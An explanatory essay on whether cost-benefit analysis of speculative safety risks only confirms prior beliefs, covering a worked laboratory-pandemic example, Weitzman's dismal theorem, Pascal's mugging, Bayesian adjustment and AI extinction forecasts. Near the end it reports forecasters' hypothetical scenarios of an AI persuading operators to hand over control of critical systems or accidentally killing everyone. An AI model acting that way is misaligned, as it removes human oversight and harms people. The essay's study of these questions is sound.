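# Cost-benefit analysis of safety regulation when the risk is speculative: does it test prior beliefs or only confirm them?

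## What does it mean to say that cost-benefit analysis only confirms prior beliefs?

Cost-benefit analysis estimates a policy's expected gains and losses in money to see whether the gains are larger. Governments apply it to safety rules in areas such as drinking water, car design, workplace chemicals and air pollution. Most of these rules address harms that have already happened, so an analyst valuing a stronger car roof, for example, can start by counting deaths in past crashes. Other safety rules guard against harms that have never happened, or have never happened on the scale that worries the rule's supporters, such as a radioactive bomb in a city centre or a catastrophe from an advanced AI system. The analyst still has to estimate the probability and size of these harms but, with few or no past cases to count, must rely largely on judgement.

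Critics object that when the risk is speculative, the analysis only returns its author's prior beliefs in numerical form. A prior belief is what a person thought, and how strongly, before seeing the analysis or the new evidence. Someone who fears the harm will enter a high probability and find that the rule's benefits exceed its costs, while someone who doesn't will enter a low probability and find the opposite. Judging this objection requires knowing what goes into the calculation and where each part comes from.

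### The calculation

In an invented example with round numbers, a government is considering a safety rule for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. An analyst first forecasts what would happen without the rule. This baseline can differ from present conditions, because laboratories might become safer or more careless on their own. Let *p* be the probability that a laboratory accident starts a pandemic in any one year of the baseline, which the analyst estimates at 1%.

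Next comes the effect of the rule. Let *e* be the share of the probability that the rule removes: here one tenth, so that the yearly chance falls from 1% to 0.9%. Let *L* be the loss if the pandemic happens, $10 trillion, and *C* the yearly cost of the rule, $2 billion in equipment, training, inspections and slower work. Then

net benefit = *p* × *e* × *L* − *C*

= 0.01 × 0.1 × $10 trillion − $2 billion

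= $10 billion − $2 billion = $8 billion a year.

The $10 billion is an expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The rule never yields that amount in any single year. In almost every year, there would have been no pandemic even without the rule, so the rule costs $2 billion and prevents nothing. About once in a thousand years, on average, it prevents a pandemic and saves $10 trillion, compared with the $2 trillion it costs over that time. Experience provides almost no check on this estimate, because a statistician counting pandemics would need something like 40,000 years of records to tell a yearly chance of 1% from one of 0.9%.

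A positive total can still leave some people worse off, as in the laboratory example, where the laboratories pay and the public benefits. According to *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, passing the test means that the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do. The agency treats the test as one of several inputs to a decision.

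### Putting money on deaths and on the future

Much of a pandemic's cost is death, so the $10 trillion already includes a dollar value for deaths. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. In the EPA's example, 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for one fewer expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

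The evidence for the value of a statistical life comes from people's choices, such as the extra wages workers accept for dangerous jobs, what buyers pay for safety options in cars, and sales of smoke detectors. Early estimates were imprecise. The agency's first guidance, in 1983, gave a range of $0.7 million to $12.9 million in 2001 dollars. Later reviews pooled dozens of studies, and agencies now use single central figures. The US Department of Transportation's figure is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose table the department keeps up to date.

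At $14.2 million each, about 700,000 deaths come to $10 trillion. In a country of 340 million people, a pandemic of that size would kill roughly 1 person in 490. The rule cuts the yearly chance of the pandemic by a tenth of a percentage point, so it lowers each resident's risk of dying by about two in a million a year. That reduction is worth about $29 to each person, and the rule costs each person about $6. Multiplying the difference by 340 million again gives a net benefit of $8 billion. The value of a statistical life was designed for small individual risks like these. People might pay more to avoid 700,000 deaths in one disaster than to avoid the same number spread over decades of separate accidents, but the multiplication assumes that they would not.

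Analysts also discount future sums, because most people prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later and because money invested today grows. At a yearly rate *r*, a gain of *B* in *t* years is worth *B* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t* today. A gain of $10 billion fifty years away is therefore worth about $3.7 billion now at 2%, but only about $340 million at 7%. If a government had to spend $2 billion today to secure that gain, the project would pass at the lower rate and fail badly at the higher one. In the laboratory example, the cost and the gain fall in the same year, so discounting reduces both by the same proportion and cannot change which is larger.

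The discount rate is partly a political choice. From 2003, the White House Office of Management and Budget recommended rates of 3% and 7% in Circular A-4, its manual for agencies conducting these analyses. In November 2023, the office replaced them with a default of 2%. Xie, in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, contrasts this with the 1.7% in a draft from that April. The Trump administration withdrew the revision in 2025.

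### Measurable risk and deep uncertainty

Arguments over discount rates and the value of a life can run for decades, but both sides can cite wages, prices and interest rates. The probability *p* is harder to support with evidence. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds can be worked out or measured, from uncertainty. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) summarises Knight's uncertainty as a situation in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in 1937, when he saw no scientific basis for calculating probabilities for a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead.

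The risks of new medicines can be measured. A regulator may worry that a drug will damage the liver. Doctors already know what liver damage is, laboratory tests detect it, and reporting systems count the cases. Trials can measure how often a given dose causes it. Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine took over a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting needed to count such harms. They put advanced AI at the far end of the scale, beyond Knight's uncertainty, because analysts cannot even list everything that might go wrong. They call this "radical uncertainty," a term from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King.

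A broader term, deep uncertainty, covers situations in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the values at stake. The laboratory rule falls somewhere in the middle because pandemics and laboratory accidents both have long records, but the record of accidents that started pandemics is too thin and disputed to estimate how often this happens.

An analyst can assign a probability even under deep uncertainty. Many decision theorists, following Frank Ramsey's work in the 1920s, hold that a probability can simply measure how strongly a person believes something, as shown by the bets that person would accept. On this view, "*p* is 1%" is a subjective probability, and it is meaningful even for an event with no precedent because it reports someone's belief. Whether it is also informative about pandemics depends on what the belief is based on, and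 the objection has force because a probability can report a belief without being informative about the event.

### Why governments ask for the numbers

In the United States, the demand for cost-benefit analysis comes more from presidents than from Congress. EPA counts only one federal environmental statute, the Safe Drinking Water Act, that explicitly requires a formal cost-benefit analysis, while the air quality provisions of the Clean Air Act forbid one. In 1981 Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12291, which barred agencies from regulating unless the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs, and required them to choose the objectives that maximise net benefit. Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, under which agencies write the rules and the Office of Management and Budget coordinates their review. Agencies must do a formal analysis for any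 rule with an effect on the economy of $100 million or more, and the laboratory rule's effect would be twenty times that. The order also requires agencies to weigh the alternative of not regulating and, as the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform notes, acknowledges that they cannot quantify everything.

Clinton's order has remained in force under every administration since. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) excerpts a November 2026 article in which two tax specialists, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, were still arguing for an exemption from the White House mandate.

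Stuart Shapiro, who once reviewed rules at the White House, writes in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) that one reason to require cost-benefit analysis is that it makes a rule's effects easier to see, which helps a president supervise the agencies. Agencies must also show courts that they acted reasonably, and *Reconciling Regulatory Impact Analyses and Agencies' Statutory Mandates for Environmental Regulations* (Schoonover and Viscusi, 2025) describes how they rely on their analyses to do so. A president's reviewers want to learn whether a rule is any good, so a negative answer is as useful to them as a positive one, but lawyers defending the rule in court can use only a positive one. A sceptic could therefore reasonably distrust an analysis written for the lawyers.

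Doubts about speculative benefits date back to the start of the requirement to weigh benefits against costs. The Cato Institute's 1981 article *Harnessing Regulation* objected that Reagan's order never explained how agencies were to show that benefits exceed costs when they cannot quantify many of either.

### Three claims inside the objection

People who say that the analysis only confirms what its author believed may mean any of three things, and different evidence bears on each.

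People who say this may mean that the result depends on assumptions, which is true of every cost-benefit analysis, including one of car roof standards. To find out whether it matters in a given case, an analyst can recalculate with other values that informed people would defend, see whether the answer changes from yes to no, and check where each value came from. If the defensible values for the cost of ventilation equipment differ by a fifth and those for *p*, the probability of harm, differ by a factor of a thousand, the problem is the uncertainty about *p*, which better accounting will not reduce.

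The analysis can test the belief that the rule is worth having, even though it cannot test the belief that *p* is 1%, which is one of its inputs. Suppose an official firmly believes that the yearly chance is 1% and supports the rule for that reason, but then learns from the engineers that it would cost $15 billion a year instead of $2 billion. The net benefit is now minus $5 billion, so the official has a good reason to drop the rule even though their view of the danger has not changed.

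The claim may also mean that readers who see a number cannot tell that it began as a story about what might happen. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this criticism of estimates of human extinction from AI. Because the criticism is about presentation and its effect on readers, one way to test it is to check whether published analyses include the reasoning behind *p*. Experiments can also test whether people trust "1%" more than "unlikely, but we would not rule it out" when the same person offers both on the same grounds.

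An estimate can be based on an invented scenario without hiding that fact. In 2024 the US government's terrorism insurance programme sent insurers a scenario in which a car bomb goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta and spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium on a light south-westerly wind. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. Carpenter and colleagues take the exercise as a model for AI risk. The estimates rested on fiction, but anyone who read them alongside the scenario could see this and dispute the wind or the size of the bomb. Because the scenario assumed that the bomb went off, the insurers estimated the damage but not the chance of such an attack. A scenario supports an estimate of the loss, *L*, much more readily than an estimate of its probability, *p*.

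In its most damaging sense, the phrase means that no result the analyst could have obtained would have changed the analyst's mind. This is a claim about people and institutions, so inspecting the formula cannot settle it. The relevant evidence is whether agencies have withdrawn or rewritten rules after an unfavourable total, whether analysts said beforehand what finding would make them change course, and whether two teams with opposite starting views end up closer together after working from the same data. A long run of published analyses that all favour the agency's rule is weak evidence, because an agency that adjusts *p* until its rule passes could produce the same published record as one that abandons every rule that fails and never publishes the failures.

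Someone can accept the point about assumptions and still reject the one about closed minds, as the official with the $15 billion estimate shows. Minds can also be closed when hardly any assumption is in dispute. An agency might have excellent accident statistics and ignore them because the minister has already promised the rule.

### Speculative costs

The objection applies to costs as well as harms, because the cost of a rule can also be speculative, especially when it consists of inventions that the rule prevents. The $2 billion in the example covers equipment, staff and lost hours, which accountants can check. Suppose an opponent adds that slowing down laboratories will slow science, and estimates a 1% chance each year that the rule will prevent a discovery worth $1 trillion. That adds $10 billion a year to *C*, and the net benefit falls from plus $8 billion to minus $2 billion. Nobody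 has observed the missing discovery or ever will, and the opponent's 1% is just as speculative as the supporter's.

Narayanan and Kapoor defend a difference in treatment, arguing that those who want government to restrict people's freedom should carry the burden of evidence. A White House memo of October 2025 goes further in that direction by letting agencies count some benefits of deregulation, such as wider private freedom, without quantifying them. A burden of proof sets who must persuade whom, and people can hold it for good political reasons, but it doesn't improve the estimate of what the lost discovery was worth.

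## How far can one uncertain assumption decide the answer?

In the laboratory example, the probability *p* alone can decide the answer. The analyst who put *p* at 1% found a net gain of $8 billion a year. A colleague who accepts every other figure but puts *p* at 0.01% finds a benefit of only $100 million against the same $2 billion cost, a net loss of $1.9 billion. The benefit equals the cost when *p* is 0.2%, so the regulation shows a net gain only if *p* is higher than that.

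The other inputs would have to be badly wrong to have the same effect. If the pandemic cost half or twice as much as expected, the first analyst would still find a gain, of $3 billion or $18 billion respectively, and the colleague would still find a loss of at least $1.8 billion. The colleague would find a gain only if the pandemic cost more than $200 trillion.

A minister who trusts both analysts equally might average their estimates to get 0.505%, which gives a net gain of about $3 billion. The rule passes even if the minister gives the first analyst only a one in five chance of being right, because 1% is so much larger than 0.01% that it largely determines the average. But estimates this far apart have another natural midpoint, 0.1%, which is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher. At 0.1% the rule loses $1 billion a year. The simple average is correct if one of the analysts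 is right and the minister can't tell which. A minister who thinks the truth probably lies between the two estimates may prefer 0.1%. The minister can't determine from the record of laboratory accidents which of these describes the situation.

### Errors in a chain of estimates

An analyst with no pandemics to count will usually calculate *p* from several other estimates. Suppose 100 laboratories handle dangerous viruses and each has a serious accident once every five years. Suppose also that one accident in ten infects a worker who goes home unaware of the infection, one such infection in twenty starts an outbreak, and one outbreak in ten becomes a pandemic. Multiplying the five numbers gives 0.01, or 1% a year. Now suppose each number could be too high or too low by a factor of 3.

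If all five are wrong by the full factor in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. *p* could then be as low as 0.004%, in which case the rule loses almost $2 billion a year, or as high as 243%, which is impossible for a probability. Independent errors tend to cancel rather than line up this way. On a logarithmic scale the errors add, and independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the combined factor is 3^√5, or about 12. That puts *p* between 0.09% and 12%, and the net benefit between a loss of $1.1 billion and a gain of about $115 billion.

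If the analyst is 90% sure of each range and the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, there is about a one in seven chance that *p* is below 0.2% and the rule isn't worth having. The average value of *p* is about 3%, well above the central estimate of 1%, because multiplying *p* by some factor raises it by more than dividing by the same factor lowers it. The expected net benefit therefore rises from $8 billion to about $28 billion, solely because the analyst has allowed for being less sure.

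The errors are not independent when one misjudged fact affects several links. For example, if laboratory training is worse than the analyst supposed, there will be more accidents and a larger share of infections will go unnoticed. The errors are also correlated when one cautious or nervous expert supplies all five numbers. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors raises the combined factor from 12 to about 70.

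An analyst who wants a particular answer needs much less than that. Lowering each of the five numbers by a factor of 1.5 brings *p* down to 0.13%, and the rule then loses about $700 million a year. Each change is well inside the stated error, so a reviewer who checked the numbers one at a time would find nothing to object to.

### The dismal theorem

Climate policy involves an even longer chain, from emissions through temperatures to regional damage and the value people place on it. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman called it a "very long chain of tenuous inferences". He argued, in a result he named the dismal theorem, that such uncertainty can dominate the whole calculation.

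The theorem concerns fat tails. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal bell curve, probability falls very quickly as outcomes become more extreme. Under the normal curve, the chance of a result more than three standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean is only 0.13%, according to Conte and Kelly's (2021) review of fat tails in environmental economics. In a fat-tailed distribution the probability falls more slowly. For example, it might fall by a factor of eight each time the size of the disaster doubles.

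Weitzman imagines a society deciding how much to give up today to have one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. The poorer that future is, the more the extra unit will be worth, and in the utility functions that economists commonly use, its worth grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the logarithm of future consumption followed a bell curve of known width, the expected worth of the extra unit would be finite. But people must infer the width from a limited number of observations. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into Student's *t*, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them thin enough for the expected worth to be finite.

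Suppose, for example, that ten observations give a tail that falls as the tenth power, and that the value of an extra unit of consumption is proportional to the inverse square of consumption. A fall in consumption to 0.0045% of today's level is twice as large on the logarithmic scale as a fall to 0.7%. It is about 1,000 times less likely, but it makes an extra unit about 22,000 times more valuable. Each further doubling widens the gap between these two factors, so the probability-weighted sum over all possible futures grows without limit.

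Weitzman didn't think any society would pay an infinite price, so he put a floor under consumption. He tied the floor to a number resembling the value of a statistical life, but applied to civilisation as a whole. The theorem is that the expected worth of the extra unit grows without limit as this number grows, however much data the society has. The floor makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on where the floor is set. In Weitzman's example, a society faces a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. If it values its survival at 1,000 times consumption per head, it would give up about 83% of its consumption to escape the danger. At 100 times, roughly the figure for an individual life, it would give up a third. Economists can learn something about the value workers place on their own lives from their willingness to accept dangerous jobs, but there are no comparable choices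 from which to estimate the value of a civilisation.

Weitzman concluded that, other things being equal, the vaguer the probability of an extreme disaster, the more weight it deserves. Many people would instead ignore a probability that is both tiny and vague. He estimated a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called such numbers "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and regarded their crudeness as part of the problem economists had to face.

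William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who pioneered climate-economy modelling, first responded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* and expanded his case in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He attacked the assumption that extra consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰. If the value of extra consumption is capped, the infinity disappears, and a thin-tailed distribution can even justify spending more than a fat-tailed one.

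Nordhaus also showed that fat tails alone do not produce the result. His simplified version applies the fat tail to consumption itself, whereas Weitzman applied it to the logarithm of consumption, a much stronger assumption. If the tail falls as the power *k*, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption stays finite if a measure of risk aversion is below *k* + 1. Nordhaus estimated *k* from economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Over ten-year periods, output per head fell by more than half in 1.1% of cases. His estimates of *k* ran from about 2.3 to 4.5, so risk aversion would have to be at least 3.3 to produce the result, and Weitzman's figure was 2. The data are a fair check on the kinds of collapse that countries have lived through, but much weaker evidence about a collapse of the whole world economy, which would leave no neighbours to trade with or send aid.

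Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about whether to treat climate studies as independent evidence. Weitzman had averaged the upper ends of the ranges in 22 studies of how far the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Nordhaus objected that this would be right only if every study used exactly the same data, because combining independent studies of one quantity should narrow the range. For example, averaging the margins of error from a sample of 10 and a sample of 10,000 gives a margin more than fifteen times too wide. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman replied that the studies were rival models and could not be treated as repeated measurements. He added that even if Nordhaus's reasoning cut a 5% chance of extreme warming to 2%, he would still find the number disturbing.

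Nordhaus's reply also points out, more importantly for regulation, that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but does not include the effect of any policy. If nothing a government can do would prevent the worst outcome, the size of that outcome should not affect what the government chooses. The worst imaginable pandemic, for example, might come from a secret weapons programme that no inspector will visit. If so, preventing it can't be counted as a benefit of the laboratory rule.

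Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a real case in which extreme outcomes dominate the analysis without limit, though he thought economists should keep looking. Weitzman accepted that analysts can easily remove the infinite result by cutting off the tail of the probability distribution, but the answer then depends on where they cut it. He still wanted economists to do the calculations and to respect any conclusion that held up under different assumptions.

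Nordhaus uses building codes to show how an analyst can check whether a conclusion holds up. Planners first decide how far houses must be from a fault line, considering only earthquakes likely to happen at least once a century. They then repeat the exercise with thousand-year and ten-thousand-year earthquakes. If the distance settles at around 100 metres, rarer earthquakes can't change the decision much. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres and then 400 and 1,000, the building code depends on the arbitrary cut-off. The laboratory calculation passes this check because it fixes the loss at $10 trillion. It might fail if the analyst added a small chance that the pandemic would end civilisation.

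The theorem also does not help in choosing between catastrophes. Weitzman gave reasons for worrying more about climate change than about genetically modified crops or asteroids, but he allowed that this ranking might be "little more than raw intuition." He also asked how to compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. An opponent of the laboratory rule could ask the same question about the discoveries the rule might prevent.

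### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The asteroid that absorbs $10 trillion, however unlikely it is, belongs to a family of problems known as Pascal's mugging. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The expected return is 100 happy days for the one he gives up, so Pascal, who is committed to maximising expected value, hands over the wallet.

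Pascal has a better defence earlier in the dialogue. When the mugger raises his offer from ten times the contents of the wallet to 2,000 times, Pascal finds repayment less likely because he doubts that the man has that much money. He loses only after he agrees to a single probability that the mugger will keep any promise, however large. Yudkowsky worried that a reasonable person's doubts might not grow fast enough. Mathematical notation can express an enormous number in a few symbols, and some formal versions of Occam's razor give a higher prior probability to hypotheses that can be stated more briefly. The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

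The same problem can arise in policy arguments that involve no magic. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger cites research on human extinction and humanity's long-term potential. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) discusses the journalist Dylan Matthews's complaint about charities that might save 10⁵⁴ future people. Matthews doubted that anyone could distinguish one tiny reduction in the risk of doom from another with dozens more zeros after the decimal point. If a supporter of the laboratory rule claimed that it protected 10⁵⁴ lives, each worth $14.2 million, the rule would pass if it cut the risk of losing them by 1 in 10⁵¹ and fail if it cut the risk by 1 in 10⁵³. No inspection or experiment could distinguish these two figures, so the result would depend on the supporter's arbitrary choice between them.

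Slate Star Codex agrees that such arguments are shaky but says that people worried about AI risk seldom use them and do not depend on them. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* warns against using the label for every high-stakes case, because the problem also requires a very small probability. Good evidence can support even a small probability. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of asteroids like the one that struck in the dinosaurs' time, which arrive about once in 100 million years, a one in a million chance per century. Searches costing roughly $100 million ruled out an imminent impact of that size, at about $10,000 for each life saved in expectation. Anyone who doubts the one in a million figure can check it against past impacts. In the laboratory example, even the sceptic's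 *p* is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the argument over it is about evidence.

### When belief should hardly move

An analyst whose conclusion is close to their starting belief may still have reasoned well. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, a person multiplies their prior odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. When the evidence is nearly as probable either way, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds should hardly change.

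Suppose two officials both think that *p* must be either 1% or 0.01%. The supporter is 90% sure that it is 1%, and the sceptic is 90% sure that it is 0.01%. They agree that forty years have passed without a pandemic from a laboratory. The chance of this is 67% if *p* is 1% and almost 100% if it is 0.01%, so the odds of the higher figure should fall by about a third. The supporter's confidence in 1% falls from 90% to 86%, and the sceptic's from 10% to 7%. They still disagree about the rule, though both have reasoned correctly. It would take about 365 years without such a pandemic before the rule's expected costs exceeded its expected benefits by the supporter's calculation.

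Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, based a general warning on this logic in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He was writing about donors who multiply rough guesses together and give to whichever charity gets the highest result, even when a better-tested charity comes close. He compares two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would choose the second. The website BeerAdvocate handles the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, 3.66, to each beer's real ones. That formula would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70.

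Karnofsky applied the same idea to estimates of how much good an action will do. Suppose experience suggests that most actions have values near 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and a new calculation gives 10. If both the prior belief and the calculation's error follow bell curves, the revised belief is a weighted average in which the more precise source counts for more. With this prior it comes to

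revised belief = estimate ÷ (1 + *s*²),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the calculation's error. If *s* is 1, the estimate of 10 moves belief to 5. If *s* is 10, belief moves only to about 0.1.

Karnofsky offered this as an answer to Pascal's mugging. When someone claims a value of *X* with so little evidence that the error is also about *X*, the revised belief is *X* ÷ (1 + *X*²). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so more extravagant promises are worth less. He contrasted this with the common precaution of assuming a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless and multiplying it by the remaining 0.01%, which a mugger can overcome by promising a large enough value.

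Under the formula, a hundred independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, have a combined error of 1 and should move belief to 5. If all hundred share the same mistake, belief should stay at about 0.1.

### The replies to Karnofsky

In the comments under the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust rough estimates towards their prior beliefs. For example, someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next. But he thought Karnofsky had confused the goal of maximising expected value, which most people in the debate accepted, with a careless way of calculating that value. He also denied that the bell curve was the right prior for a case like the mugging.

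The second criticism is more serious. The LessWrong essay *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* points out that under Karnofsky's prior, a true value of 10 is about 10²² times less likely than a value of 0. Anyone who held that prior had all but ruled out the claim before looking at the evidence. If a fairly precise calculation then gave 10, the sensible response would be to doubt the prior, not to settle on 5. With a fat-tailed prior such as a Cauchy distribution centred on 0 with a scale of 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 moves belief to about 9.8, compared with 5 under the bell curve.

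Weitzman and Nordhaus were arguing about much the same choice. Vague evidence of an enormous harm has almost no effect on the decision if the prior is thin-tailed, but the harm can dominate the decision if the tail is fat enough. Evidence about extremes is scarce almost by definition, so past data alone are seldom enough to determine which prior is right.

The prior's width matters as well as its shape. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post, David Barry, started from a published estimate that treating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis could save a life for $100. He assumed that this figure came from the most cost-effective 5% of charities in the field. The typical charity then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10. Changing only the assumption about how much charities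 vary therefore changes the result by a factor of 17.

Karnofsky did not claim to have a formula for the prior. He preferred to state an intuition openly and let others criticise it, though he conceded that people can use gut feeling as an excuse to believe what they want. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) questions Bayesian adjustment as a cure for a related problem, the optimiser's curse. Someone who picks the highest of many rough estimates will usually pick one that is too high, because overestimates are more likely to rank first. A ministry that ranks fifty imaginable disasters by expected loss and regulates the first on the list will probably overestimate the danger. In principle it should lower the estimate, but it has to decide by how much, and for disasters without precedent it has no average of past cases to adjust towards.

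These replies don't refute the basic point that weak evidence should move belief only a little, and that people with different priors can reasonably still disagree. The mistake is to present a prior belief as new evidence. If a supporter enters 1% for *p* and publishes the resulting gain of $8 billion, a minister may take the figure as a new reason to think that laboratories are dangerous, even though nobody learned anything about laboratory accidents in producing it. Repetition makes the mistake worse. If a hundred reports copy a single estimate of 10 whose error is 10, belief should stay at about 0.1, but a reader who thinks they are independent studies will move to 5.

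The LessWrong essay warns of the same error within Bayesian adjustment itself. If an expert's estimate already includes the expert's scepticism, a reader who lowers it for being implausible counts that scepticism twice. The essay recommends that people share likelihood ratios separately from their conclusions. An analyst of the laboratory rule could report that forty quiet years cut the odds of 1% against 0.01% by a third, and the supporter and the sceptic could each apply that to their own prior odds.

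## Do probability estimates for unprecedented disasters carry information?

A likelihood ratio determines how far people should revise a belief, but they have to get the starting belief from somewhere else. The two officials in the laboratory example began 90% and 10% sure that *p* was 1%, and forty quiet years could not show whose starting belief was better justified. Forecasters have the same problem on a larger scale when they estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

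The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024) that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic: pointing to the record of similar events, deriving the probability from a theory, or relying on personal judgement. In their view all three fail for extinction from AI, so governments should not base policy on these estimates.

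### Records, theories and judgement

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases from which an analyst estimates the frequency of a new event. No reference class is uniquely correct, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to forecast this way. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent twenty years studying forecasters, gives the example of Greece leaving the euro. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, all of which have happened before.

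To estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, people have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is relevant to the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They accept that extinction from AI differs only in degree from the cases Tetlock studied.

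A good enough theory can make up for the lack of a historical record. Sherlock Holmes said he had a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect, because he had worked out that the man was searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them. Asteroids are the best real example. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as their energy rises, so they can extend the curve to impacts larger than any on record. Using data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics, they can also estimate the energy needed to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. They can then use the curve to estimate the probability of an impact with that energy, even though no human has witnessed such a catastrophe.

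So a probability can be informative without a precedent. The asteroid calculation works because the same physical process produces small and large impacts, and because asteroids don't change course in response to people. AI forecasters have tried something similar by assuming that a human-level system would need about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption far weaker than those about asteroids, and it concerns only when such a system might arrive. The laboratory example falls in between, because inspectors can count accidents and infected workers, much as astronomers count small impacts, but have too few outbreaks to extrapolate to pandemics with any confidence.

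That leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers." The Slate Star Codex blogger Scott Alexander has long defended probabilities for events that happen only once, such as a particular election or the first landing on Mars, most recently in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that such probabilities are legitimate in principle, but they argue that forecasters have too little evidence about this event. The best place to check is the largest exercise in which forecasters tried to estimate its probability.

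### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. It recruited 169 people, some of them experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and the rest superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's forecasts and reasons.

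The organisers offered money for persuading others as well as for accuracy. Forecasters can't be paid in 2100 for correctly predicting extinction, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded those who best predicted other participants' answers. This method, called reciprocal scoring, had produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this result applies to such distant questions. Reciprocal scoring encourages honest effort if effort brings people closer to the truth and if they have no easier way to guess what others will say. But when evidence is scarce, effort may not help, and participants in a future tournament could copy the medians from this one, which would bring their estimates closer together without adding any information.

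The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more, and a quarter gave estimates too close to zero to distinguish from it on a graph. The AI experts' upper quartile was therefore at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile, about the same gap as between the two analysts of the laboratory rule.

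The participants also wrote down their reasons, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider more revealing than the numbers. Few used quantitative models. Some imagined an AI that persuades the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or one that accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Others thought an AI that needed resources would look for them in space and leave the Earth alone. A reader can't use these stories to decide that the probability is 3% rather than 0.3%.

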